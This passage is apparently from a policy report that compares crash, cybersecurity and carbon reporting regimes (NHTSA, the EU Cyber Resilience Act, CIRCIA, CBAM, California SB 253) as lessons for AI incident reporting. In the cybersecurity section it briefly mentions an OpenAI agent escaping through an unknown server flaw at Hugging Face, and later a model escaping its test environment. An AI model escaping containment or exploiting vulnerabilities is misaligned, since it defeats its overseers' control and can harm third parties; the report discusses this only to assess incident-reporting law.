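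Many of the deadlines Tesla may have missed no longer exist, but NHTSA can still enforce them. A two-sentence footnote in the 2025 order states that earlier versions remain enforceable, including against companies that reported late or untruthfully. The EU's AI Act has no comparable look-back provision.

### The first counts and the latest

NHTSA published its first figures in June 2022, covering roughly the first ten months of reports. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes of vehicles with driver assistance, and Waymo for 62 of the 130 reported crashes of vehicles with automated driving.

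The agency's downloadable files now run to 15 May 2026. In a notice later that month, the agency estimated how many new crash reports it would receive each year.

| | First release, about ten months to May 2022 | NHTSA's yearly estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | 392 crashes | 3,704 reports |
| Automated driving | 130 crashes | 5,425 reports |

The right-hand column gives estimates rather than totals, although NHTSA says the figure for driver assistance is consistent with the reports it has received under the 2025 rules. About 2,810 of the yearly reports on automated driving would cover crashes serious enough to fall under the five-day deadline.

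These increases do not show that the technology has become more dangerous, because many more automated vehicles are on the road than in 2022 and the reporting criteria have changed. Robotaxi fleets have grown especially fast, and their operators must report minor collisions that makers of driver assistance systems do not have to report.

### Why the counts cannot rank companies

The most obvious gap in the reports is that companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. In May 2026, NHTSA refused requests to require mileage. It described the order as an early-warning system, not a way to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation.

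Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash. Others send little or nothing, so the manufacturer learns of a crash only if the owner contacts it, and may never find out that driver assistance was on. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a company with good data may therefore report more crashes than one without.

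Tesla is the clearest example. By December 2024 it had reported more than 1,500 crashes to NHTSA, and it accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by all companies. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with this technology on the road than its competitors and collected more crash data in real time. The reports don't show how much of Tesla's total is due to fleet size and data collection and how much to poor driving, so his explanation does not establish that Tesla's systems are safe.

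The order does not fix this imbalance, because it requires companies to report the crashes they know about but not to equip their cars to detect more. A manufacturer that invests in monitoring therefore reports more crashes and gets worse press. AI developers would have the same incentive to monitor less under any law that makes each company's incident count public without requiring a minimum level of monitoring.

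A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items in a crash report confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Readers need all three to judge whether the system was at fault. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, ask what the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, supports extending the order but objects to the loss of incident details. NHTSA replied that federal law protects confidential business information and that it had already limited what companies can claim as confidential.

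Duplicate reports also distort the totals. Before June 2025, a carmaker, a software supplier and a fleet operator might each have had to report the same crash. One report is now usually enough, but NHTSA may still count a crash twice if it cannot match the reports. Companies have also sometimes reported driver assistance systems as automated driving, or the reverse, which makes the split between the two less reliable.

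The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, argues in *NHTSA Standing General Order Crash Data* that the data alone cannot show how safe these systems are. That is correct, but manufacturers that track mileage could supply much of the missing context by publishing it.

### What the reports led to

The data is more useful for spotting patterns than for comparing companies. By December 2024, NHTSA had used it in investigations of crashes involving six companies. In October 2024, the agency opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust while the company's Full Self-Driving system was on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Each report might not have stood out alone, but together they suggested that the system might not work properly when its cameras had a poor view.

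Recalls are harder to attribute to the order. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. NHTSA opened the investigation behind that recall in August 2021 because of earlier crashes into parked emergency vehicles, when it had only a few weeks of reports. Later reports probably added evidence, but the agency would have investigated without them.

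Many of the failures that worried officials in 2026 did not have to be reported. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* describes Waymo cars that repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Others drove through construction zones at speed, which led the company to recall thousands of vehicles. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA warned developers in July of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, including by blocking ambulances. If a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, its operator has nothing to report under the order because there was no crash.

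In 2026, NHTSA rejected a proposal to add near misses to its crash reporting requirements because of the extra work for companies. The agency could still require reports of a few specific events that are easy to recognise and could kill someone if repeated, such as passing a school bus with its stop sign out or blocking an emergency vehicle. This would avoid the need for a complete list of near misses, which would be long and hard to define. California's AI law has a similar gap for near misses.

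### Still no standard after five years

As of early December 2026, the United States had no national performance standard for automated driving. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a programme called AV STEP for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, but later withdrew it, according to the law firm Sidley. In a March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described continuing research into how to test these systems, including simulations and trials that mix real and virtual obstacles.

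Meanwhile, most of the agency's rulemaking has removed obstacles for driverless vehicles. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), for instance, would exempt vehicles without manual controls from having to display the gear position. In July 2026 the agency also let the robotaxi maker Zoox put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into commercial service for two years, although they do not meet parts of eight standards. NHTSA can adjust the conditions of this permission as the technology develops, so it partly substitutes for a standard, but it applies only to Zoox.

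Work on a general standard has started. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda gave October 2026 as the date for a first call for comments on how to assess automated driving. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a review dated 19 November, covers October's proposals on tyres and vehicle lights but does not mention that call. Even if NHTSA published the call on time, it would still have to propose a rule, take comments again and issue a final version.

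NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that officials want to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that the agency is helping to fund a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards. If the consortium takes the full three years from its announcement in July 2026, it will finish about six months after the term ends.

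NHTSA has received thousands of crash reports but still needs new data, partly because of how it designed the order. A standard needs repeatable tests and a level of performance that a vehicle must reach. Crash reports can suggest which situations to test, but without mileage data they cannot show how often a system fails in those situations or whether it does better than a human driver. NHTSA asked for the data it needed to find defects, which was reasonable in 2021, and has since declined to widen the collection. A regulator that expects reports to support a later standard should decide at the start which measurements the standard will need, and collect at least some of them from the first day.

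The order also gave NHTSA no deadline for setting a safety standard. The wait was tolerable because NHTSA could investigate defects and seek recalls of dangerous vehicles without one. Most AI regulators would have fewer such powers. In California, for example, the office that receives AI incident reports cannot order a developer to withdraw or repair a model, so a long wait for safety standards would leave the public less protected from dangerous models than from dangerous vehicles.

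## Cybersecurity: incident reports ahead of product rules

The EU now collects reports of cyberattacks before its security rules apply, but it cannot impose fines until later. American road-safety officials also collected crash reports before they had a driving standard, but they could already fine companies that failed to report.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for connected products such as baby monitors, routers and phone apps. Manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and attacks since 11 September 2026. Most of the security requirements start on 11 December 2027.

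The United States passed a law on cyber incident reporting in 2022, more than two years before the EU did. No company has to report under it yet, because the responsible agency has not issued its final rule.

### Three reports on one event

The European duty covers two kinds of event, actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it against a system without the owner's permission, so a serious flaw that nobody has exploited does not trigger a report. An incident is severe if it damages, or could damage, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it lets malicious code into the product or its users' systems.

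The manufacturer files up to three reports on each event. They go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national cybersecurity response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its product security decisions. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) lists the fields on the form, although its annex swaps the two deadlines for the final report.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
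|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Manufacturer, product and countries of sale; for an incident, whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious or unlawful act |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | General nature of the flaw or incident, measures taken, steps users can take |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Severity, impact, details of the fix, the attacker if known |
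| Final report on an incident | One month after the 72-hour notification | Severity, impact, likely cause, measures taken |

Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) describes Commission guidance under which a manufacturer becomes "aware" when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting period runs through weekends, but Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains that an unnoticed support ticket that arrives outside business hours does not start it. NHTSA is stricter with carmakers, whose reporting period starts with an unverified complaint.

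The deadline for the final report on a vulnerability is weak because it depends on a fix. Werry and colleagues note that the Act does not strictly require manufacturers to fix the vulnerabilities they report until the other duties start in December 2027. A manufacturer that offers neither a fix nor a workaround therefore never has to file the final report. The response team can request an interim update, but may have to do so repeatedly.

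For products sold before the Act applied, this gap is permanent unless someone substantially modifies them after December 2027. Manufacturers must report attacks on these products, including ones they no longer support, but the security requirements don't cover them. The maker of a router sold in 2024 may have to report attacks on it for years without the Act ever requiring a repair. The reports should still show authorities which old devices attackers are using. The AI Act, by contrast, gives providers of older general-purpose models two extra years before any duty applies.

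### How far the Act covers AI

For AI products, coverage depends largely on where the software runs. Under the Commission's guidance, summarised in Heuking's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software that people install on their own devices but not software that runs only on remote servers and is used through a browser. A chatbot's phone app is therefore covered. The model behind the app counts as part of the product if the app needs it to work and the app's maker is responsible for developing it. The same chatbot in a browser would generally fall outside the Act, as would a model that an app maker rents from another company.

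The Act also excludes some AI that could injure people. It does not cover software built into cars, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists medical devices among the products excluded from it because of older sector rules.

Whether a maker must report under this Act also depends on the type of failure. If attackers trick an installed AI assistant into handing over a user's files, its maker probably has to report it. Dangerous medical advice from the assistant is not reportable, because the product's security is intact.

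The break-in at Hugging Face happened two months before the reporting duty began, but it illustrates the duty's limits. OpenAI's agent escaped through an unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages. If the Act had applied and covered that software, its maker, not OpenAI, would have had to report the flaw. The maker could have questioned whether an escaped AI agent is a "malicious actor", though the severe-incident category does not require malice. Either way, authorities would have learned about the flaw in the server but little about the model that exploited it.

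The European Commission is working on guidance about how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together, including on incident reporting. It was aiming to adopt the guidance by the end of 2026, according to its minutes of the *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026).

### Whether the fines already apply

Some coverage of the September date suggests that authorities can already punish companies. Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Wave*, called it the first deadline "with real teeth" and stated the maximum fine. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) told companies that the duty "can be enforced as of today". NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, labels 11 September a "Key Enforcement Date" in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

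The legal text, however, indicates that the fines start later than the reporting duty. Article 71 of the European Union regulation provides that it "shall apply from 11 December 2027", with two exceptions. One brings forward the reporting duty in Article 14 to 11 September 2026, and the other brings forward the chapter on the bodies that assess products. Neither mentions Article 64, which contains the fines. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 64 CRA*, a law firm's annotated copy of the text, accordingly marks that article as applicable from 11 December 2027.

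The EU has therefore created a reporting-only period of exactly 15 months, three months longer than the one for general-purpose AI models.

This strict reading has the awkward result of also postponing Article 16, which governs the reporting platform that manufacturers already use, and Article 17, which provides that notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability. Article 14 expressly requires manufacturers to use the Article 16 platform but does not mention fines, and courts expect a clear legal basis for a penalty. This weakens the argument that Article 64 can operate early if Article 16 can. ENISA also reads Article 71 strictly when it gives December 2027 as the start of reporting by open-source software stewards, whose duty is in Article 24.

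The uncertainty about Article 17 is more troubling. A manufacturer that reports an attack in early 2027 may not be able to rely on the article's protection, at a time when there are no fines and other reasons to report matter more. The Commission could at least state publicly that it considers the protection to be in force.

A member state might still try to introduce its own penalty sooner, because Article 64 leaves the detailed penalty rules to member states and the reporting duty already binds companies. Neither Freshfields nor Heuking mentions such a penalty. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* lists only the Act's own fines and gives no starting date for them.

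Once fines begin, the maximum for failing to report will be €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Even after the 15 months end, micro and small enterprises will be exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for early warnings, though they will still have to submit them. According to Sorena's *penalties and fines*, the published text accidentally left the relevant fines out of this exemption, and a July 2025 correction added them.

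The Act's penalty and transitional articles do not provide for retroactive penalties. But a manufacturer that still has not reported a known attack when fines begin would probably face the argument, as an AI provider would, that its breach is continuing. A manufacturer that learned of an exploited flaw before 11 September 2026 never has to report it, according to the Commission guidance cited in ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

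### What authorities can do in the meantime

National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act, but their powers under it do not apply yet either. Article 13, which requires manufacturers to hand over documents on request, applies from December 2027, and Article 64 sets the fine for misleading answers.

Article 14 already allows a response team to ask for an interim report on an event, and to warn users itself if the manufacturer has not done so in time. Both powers depend on a notification the team has already received, so they give it more influence over a company that reported than over one that concealed an attack.

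Other laws already penalize some failures to report attacks. If an attack exposes personal data, the company responsible for the data may have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours and can be fined if it doesn't. Manufacturers therefore risk the least when they conceal attacks that expose no personal data, such as the takeover of a factory controller.

### The reporting platform's first weeks

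ENISA opened the platform on 11 September, the day the reporting duty began (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). Manufacturers could not register beforehand, so a company can file up to 20 notifications while the response team is still verifying that its representative works for it.

The first version is in English only, and companies must type each report into a web form because their software cannot submit it directly. A report sent to the wrong country's team may become invalid, and the company would then have to file again.

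The platform also miscalculates the deadline for the 72-hour notification, counting 48 hours from the early warning instead of 72 hours from when the manufacturer became aware. If a company learns of an attack at noon on Monday and sends its warning two hours later, the platform shows the next report as overdue from 2 p.m. on Wednesday, although the legal deadline is noon on Thursday. ENISA has said it will correct this in a later release.

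Such faults are a good argument for starting without fines, since nobody will then be fined for a software error. The 15 months also give ENISA time to settle what happens during an outage. It currently tells manufacturers to file once the platform works again, but does not explain whether the legal deadline moves.

The Act allows anyone to voluntarily report unexploited flaws and near misses, but the platform does not yet accept these reports. ENISA has left this function for a later phase, so outsiders have to contact a national team directly. Authorities therefore get less information during a period meant mainly for learning.

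ENISA's FAQ, updated on 15 October, gives no count of reports. New entries explain how to cancel a notification sent by mistake and why ENISA might contact a company that has reported a flaw, which suggests that some reports had arrived. ENISA must produce its first analysis of trends by 11 September 2028, which is also the Commission's deadline for assessing the platform. Both documents could therefore appear nine months after fines begin. A count in mid-2027, by country and type of event, would show whether companies were using the platform, early enough to respond before fines begin.

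A low count might mean only that manufacturers don't know about the duty. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by the Linux Foundation and a partner organisation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act in 2026, up from the year before. As with the Minnesota factories that missed the toxic chemical rules, contacting these companies may achieve more than threatening them.

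### The American law that is waiting for its rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It will require organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and finance, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

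Congress left CISA to decide who must report and which incidents count. Nobody has to report under the law until the agency's final rule takes effect, so the start of reporting depends on when CISA is ready. CISA has repeatedly missed its target dates for the rule.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | CISA published a proposed rule |
| October 2025 | CISA missed the deadline set by Congress |
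| May 2026 | CISA missed its own target |
| September 2026 | CISA missed a second target |
| 1 October 2026 | CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review |

Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) describes the first missed dates, and Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) covers the last two steps. The CIRCIA rule is likely to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The reporting duty would then start almost five years after the law passed, compared with less than two years in the EU.

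Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope, clearer terms and less overlap with other federal reporting rules, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, then delayed public meetings in the spring of 2026.

The wait may have improved the rule. About 72,000 of the covered organisations are defence contractors that already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies that report to another federal agency will not need to report again if that agency has a sharing agreement with CISA. In the EU, a single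 attack can still trigger reporting duties under several laws with different thresholds and recipients, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

But comments on a draft show what companies expect to find difficult, not how attackers break in. CISA has had to choose its thresholds before seeing any reports made under them, and it has gone more than four years without compulsory reports. European authorities can compare real reports with the Act's definitions while manufacturers prepare for the security requirements. The EU could start sooner because legislators put the definitions and deadlines in the Act.

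The European sequence also has drawbacks. Manufacturers had only six weeks to study the Commission's guidance before the duty began. The platform may also accumulate details of unfixed flaws, which would be useful to an attacker. The Act lets response teams delay sharing sensitive reports for this reason, but other countries then receive their warnings later.

### Raising the pressure on one company at a time

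CIRCIA also has an unusual way of dealing with companies that do not report. It sets no fine for the initial failure. If CISA has reason to believe that a company has hidden an incident, it can take three steps:

1. It asks the company for information.
2. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, a binding order to hand over the information.
3. If the company does not comply, CISA can refer the case to the attorney general, who can bring a civil suit. A court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

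Enforcement therefore escalates with each company's conduct rather than on a common date. A hospital that misunderstood the rule may receive only a letter, while a company that conceals an attack can be taken to court within the same month. CISA must also consider how hard the incident was to recognise and how familiar the organisation was with the reporting procedures, so newcomers can get some leniency without a general grace period. This escalation also avoids the European problem of retroactive punishment, because a court punishes only a refusal that came after the order.

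The law's first enforcement step, a request from CISA, has the same weakness as a cure period. The law treats a company's answer like an ordinary report, with the same legal protections, so the company can wait to see whether a request arrives. The second step, a subpoena, is much more serious because the government can use what it obtains in regulatory or criminal proceedings. A company with something to hide therefore has a strong reason to answer the request, but much less reason to report before receiving one.

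CISA also has to suspect a company before it can send the letter, which is difficult with 316,000 organisations to watch. An AI regulator would have an easier task because it could require regular statements from the few frontier developers, as NHTSA once did from carmakers, and reserve subpoenas for answers that conflicted with other evidence. Regular statements would still not provide early warnings, since someone who stole a model's weights could copy them many times before the next statement was due.

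A legislature could use the ladder during a reporting-only period, when the regulator cannot fine anyone for a missing report but still needs to find out what happened. European authorities will have no such tool under the Cyber Resilience Act until December 2027. Before then, they can ask a manufacturer about an attack it has hidden, but the Act does not oblige the manufacturer to answer.

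## Carbon reporting before carbon payments

The EU's carbon border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), began with a 27-month reporting phase called the "transitional period", from 1 October 2023 to 31 December 2025. Importers of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen had to file quarterly reports on the greenhouse gases released in making their goods, but paid nothing for those emissions. They must pay for the emissions from making goods imported from 2026 onward.

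The charge is meant to stop factories from moving abroad to avoid the EU's carbon price. Importers buy certificates to cover the emissions from producing their goods and can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

National authorities could fine an importer €10 to €50 for each tonne of emissions it failed to report, which means this was not strictly a reporting-only period. The EU had postponed the payment for emissions but not the penalty for not reporting them, so the phase resembled NHTSA's crash reporting.

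### The first deadline

The first reports were due on 31 January 2024, and most importers missed the deadline. In Germany, fewer than 10% of the 20,000 companies that officials expected to report had done so, and Sweden had received 11% of the reports it expected, according to AlCircle's *EU's ambitious CBAM needs to improve its compliance rates*, citing the Financial Times.

Part of the trouble was technical. *CBAM portal request delay button*, a notice from Germany's emissions trading authority (DEHSt), explains that the software arrived late and had faults. On 1 February the Commission, which ran the portal, added a button that let importers request 30 more days. It had also advised national authorities not to penalise companies that had difficulty submitting their first report, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission extends first CBAM report submission deadline*.

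Jürgen Landgrebe of Germany's environment agency gave a more important reason: most importers did not know they had to report. A firm that orders a few boxes of screws from Turkey may not think of itself as a steel importer. The button may have helped by accident, since a company that asked for more time at least knew about the duty.

The German figure may overstate compliance. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a review of the transitional period, reports about 200,000 importers in 2024, including 37,000 in one unnamed member state. If that state was Germany, fewer than 6% of its importers had filed.

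### From default values to real data

An importer rarely knows how much carbon dioxide a foreign steelworks emitted, so in December 2023 the Commission published default values, which are average emissions for each type of product. Importers could use them without limit in their first three reports. From the third quarter of 2024, they could use estimates only for complex goods, and for no more than 20% of the emissions, according to VATupdate's *Commission publishes default values for determining embedded emissions during CBAM transitional period* (2023).

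| Quarter | Imports reported with actual emissions | Same, for consignments above 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 to Q2 2024 | 8–11% | 25–31% |
| Q3 2024 | 46% | 90–93% |
| Q4 2024 | 46% | 90–93% |
| Q1 2025 | 52% | 90–93% |
| Q2 2025 | 53% | 90–93% |

The share of real data hardly moved for three quarters and then quadrupled in the quarter when the rule changed. Practice alone would probably have produced a smoother rise, so most of the increase was due to the fixed date. A year later, about half of all imports still lacked real data. Importers were allowed to select "actual values not available" if they could show that they had asked their suppliers for the data without success.

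The Commission describes these figures as a substantial increase in compliance, but they cover only filed reports. They don't show how many importers filed nothing, so they cannot be compared with the 10% from Germany. In a Deloitte survey, only 6% of the German companies surveyed said they could report actual emissions, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German companies struggling to fulfil CBAM emissions reporting requirements*. Both results can be true, because a few large importers with well-organised suppliers account for a large share of imports.

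The reports were most useful for fixing the reporting form. Some importers wrote decimals with a comma, others with a point. Some confused kilograms with tonnes, an error of a factor of a thousand. A few entered Türkiye as "TC", the international code for the Turks and Caicos Islands. The Commission found the unit errors by comparing the reports with customs and trade data, then removed redundant fields and added automatic checks. The most common errors had almost disappeared by the second quarter of 2024.

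Nobody had independently verified the emissions figures. During the transitional period, importers gained nothing by understating them because no payment depended on them, but importers also had little reason to be careful. From 2026, a lower figure saves the importer money, and the law requires outside verification.

Some companies may have responded before any payment was due. The European Commission cites an early study of Indian steel exports to the EU, in which firms with relatively low emissions raised their prices by 2–3% while prices at high-emission firms fell by about 9%. Buyers were presumably anticipating the charge, since reporting cost the same for clean and dirty steel. A reporting phase with a known end date can therefore change behaviour, while an open-ended one, such as South Korea's deferral of AI fines, may not have the same effect.

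### Finding the 50-tonne threshold

The original law exempted only consignments worth up to €150, and the Commission had expected it to cover about 20,000 importers a year, but it covered ten times as many. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), roughly 80% of them accounted for 0.1% of the emissions, while 10% accounted for more than 99%. The median small importer bought goods worth about €1,600 a year and would have spent at least €5,440 a year on paperwork once the full scheme began.

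In February 2025 the Commission proposed exempting anyone who imports no more than 50 tonnes of cement, fertiliser, aluminium, iron and steel a year. The EU adopted the change that October. To choose the number, officials first decided that at least 99% of emissions had to stay in the scheme. They then estimated each importer's emissions with a simple sum:

importer's emissions = total, over all its products, of (tonnes imported × default emissions per tonne)

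Suppose, using invented figures, that one company imports 30 tonnes of steel at 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne and 5 tonnes of aluminium at 8. Its goods embody 60 + 40 = 100 tonnes of emissions. Another company imports 60 tonnes of cement at 0.8, which embodies 48 tonnes. Because the exemption depends on weight, the first company is exempt and the second is not, although the first has about twice the emissions. The Commission accepted such results because a company can weigh its imports far more easily than it can calculate their emissions.

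Officials tested several thresholds:

| Yearly threshold | Importers exempted | Emissions still covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 83% | 99.81% |
| 50 tonnes | 91% | 99.27% |
| 70 tonnes | 92% | 99.06% |
| 150 tonnes | 94.5% | 98.38% |
| 500 tonnes | 97% | 96.43% |

A threshold of 70 tonnes would also have met the 99% target and exempted about 2,000 more importers. The Commission chose a lower threshold to leave a margin, and it would recalculate the threshold if trade patterns shifted enough.

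### Data or lobbying

The quarterly reports contributed almost nothing to this calculation. The tonnages came from customs declarations, which importers file anyway, and the Commission had published the default values before the first reports were due. If officials had analysed customs data this way in 2022, they might have noticed the 200,000 importers before asking any of them to report. The reports would also have been a poor basis for the calculation, because these small importers were probably the least likely to have filed.

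The official account gives the reports a larger role. The opening recital of the amending law from the Council of the EU (2025) says that both the analysis of quarterly reports and exchanges with stakeholders showed what to simplify. This is partly plausible, since low filing rates and complaints revealed that small importers were struggling, even if they could not show where to set the exemption threshold.

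Business groups had pressed for relief from the start. BusinessEurope (2024), a federation of employers' associations, asked the Commission to allow default values until at least the end of 2024, and throughout the transitional period for low-value imports. The Commission kept to its schedule, but the later exemption gave small importers much more than the federation had requested, freeing most of them from the whole scheme.

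By then the politics had changed. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness appeared in September 2024, and two months later EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission promised to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones, and according to its working document, the CBAM exemption would help meet those targets. Political pressure probably determined that the rules would be loosened and when. Customs data then limited the damage, because officials could show how much coverage each option would lose. Without the data, legislators might have exempted all small companies, including those that import a lot of steel.

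The same law moved the first sale of certificates from 2026 to 1 February 2027, though importers still owe payment for goods they bring in during 2026. The stated reason was to give companies time to prepare, and the choice was not based on emissions figures. The authorities needed time as well. Despite the fixed end date, in December 2025 they had yet to sign the agreement for jointly buying the sales platform, and only 5,902 importers had applied for the authorisation that about 18,000 were expected to need.

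California's plastic packaging law shows the risk of basing a rule on incomplete reports. Producers must cut new single-use plastic to 25% below 2023 sales by 2032. The state's waste agency had estimated those sales at 2.9 million tons. Only about half of the producers filed reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plastic producers face scrutiny after half fail to report data* (2026), yet in November 2026 the agency adopted the industry's proposed figure of 1.03 million tons. This shrank the required cut from about 725,000 tons to about 250,000.

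The agency's first estimate may have been too high, and it plans to correct the new one every year. But under such a system, each producer that doesn't report makes the target easier for all producers to meet. The EU avoided this problem because its tonnages did not depend on who had reported. An AI regulator that sets thresholds from developers' own incident counts will have the same problem as California unless it has another source of data.

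### California's forgiving first year

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote California's climate disclosure law, SB 253. It requires American companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to disclose their emissions every year. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own sources, Scope 2 those from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys, and Scope 3 those of its suppliers and customers. Scope 1 and 2 disclosures were due in 2026 and Scope 3 disclosures in 2027. Companies that do not comply risk penalties of up to $500,000 a year, according to Holland & Knight's *Proceed With Caution* (2026).

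In December 2024 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which administers the law, announced that it would not penalise incomplete first reports made in good faith. Like South Korea, CARB used enforcement discretion, but only for one reporting cycle. The announcement irritated legislators and raised the prospect of oversight hearings, according to Bledsoe, Buffa and colleagues (2025) in *CARB Will Not Fully Enforce California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act*.

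CARB's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026) gave the details in September 2026. A company could send an existing annual report, figures it had already given to another programme, or a completed template. It did not need the outside check that the statute requires from 2026. CARB asked companies that were not collecting emissions data in December 2024, and had no plans to, only for a letter saying so.

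The concession favoured the companies that had measured least. A firm that had begun counting its emissions in 2024 had to disclose them, while a competitor that had never measured its own could submit a single page. CARB also announced the concession 23 months before the eventual deadline, so companies had much less reason to start measuring in 2025. CARB could instead have excused errors and gaps but still required every company to submit an estimate.

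The letters are useful because they show that a company knows about the law and put a claim on record that others can test, for instance by finding an old sustainability report. American carmakers' monthly statements that they had no crashes to report worked similarly until 2025. But CARB only "requests" the letter, so it is unclear what a company risks by sending nothing.

The 2026 cycle ran late because CARB withdrew its regulation in June to make changes and moved the deadline from 10 August to 10 November, according to National Law Review's *California Defers Scope 1 and Scope 2 GHG Reporting Deadline* (2026). The final version took effect on 12 October, leaving companies 29 days to report. That month CARB also wrote to companies that the law might cover, according to Crowell & Moring's *CA SB 253* (2026). European authorities might have received more reports in January 2024 if they had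 used customs records to identify and contact companies in the same way.

About 2,500 companies had to report, including the big AI developers. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report before. By early December, CARB had not released a count of filings. It aims to publish the results, including the letters, by 8 February 2027, 90 days after the deadline, according to Legal 500's *SB 253 Is Official* (2026).

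The number of letters will matter as much as the number of reports, because it will show how many companies used the concession. The emissions figures will be hard to compare, since companies could choose their format and the factors for converting electricity into emissions. CARB started work on the 2027 rules before it received the first reports, but it has not yet issued a draft, so it can still learn from those reports.

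### Facts and contested assessments

The day before the deadline, a federal appeals court refused to block Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting. Business groups had argued that the law violates the right to free speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the judges regarded Scope 1 and 2 figures as facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, and accepted studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7–8%. The judges found the Scope 3 requirement probably unconstitutional because it concerns the conduct of third parties. They reached the same conclusion about a companion law, SB 261, which requires companies to publish their assessments of climate-related financial risk.

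The ruling is preliminary, and the judges were divided. A lower court must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without Scope 3. But the distinction could matter for American AI laws. An incident report resembles Scope 1 reporting because it describes what happened to a developer's own model. A published assessment of catastrophic risk requires a judgement about a disputed future, so a developer could argue that it resembles the disclosures under SB 261. That argument would be weaker against confidential reports to a regulator, since the climate laws concern public statements.

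### How far carbon resembles AI

Carbon reporting most closely resembles AI reporting under rules that cover many small firms. The Commission misjudged the number of importers by a factor of ten, and could easily be as wrong about the number of high-risk AI systems, such as employers' recruitment software. Importers also depended on foreign factories for their figures, just as a company that builds a product on someone else's AI model depends on that developer's logs. In both cases, the firm that must report may not have the information, and fining it does not give it access.

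A missing AI incident report is harder to detect than a missing carbon report. Every steel importer has emissions to report each quarter, and customs officers have a record of the steel, so a missing report is visible at once. Regulators have no equivalent record of a model escaping from its test environment.

Emissions can also be added together, so a rule that exempts the companies responsible for 1% of emissions misses that 1%. Harm from AI may be much less predictable, and a small developer with no previous incidents could cause the worst one of the decade. Thresholds based on computing power or revenue rest on the assumption that danger grows with size, and no data comparable to the customs records yet shows how much harm they leave out.

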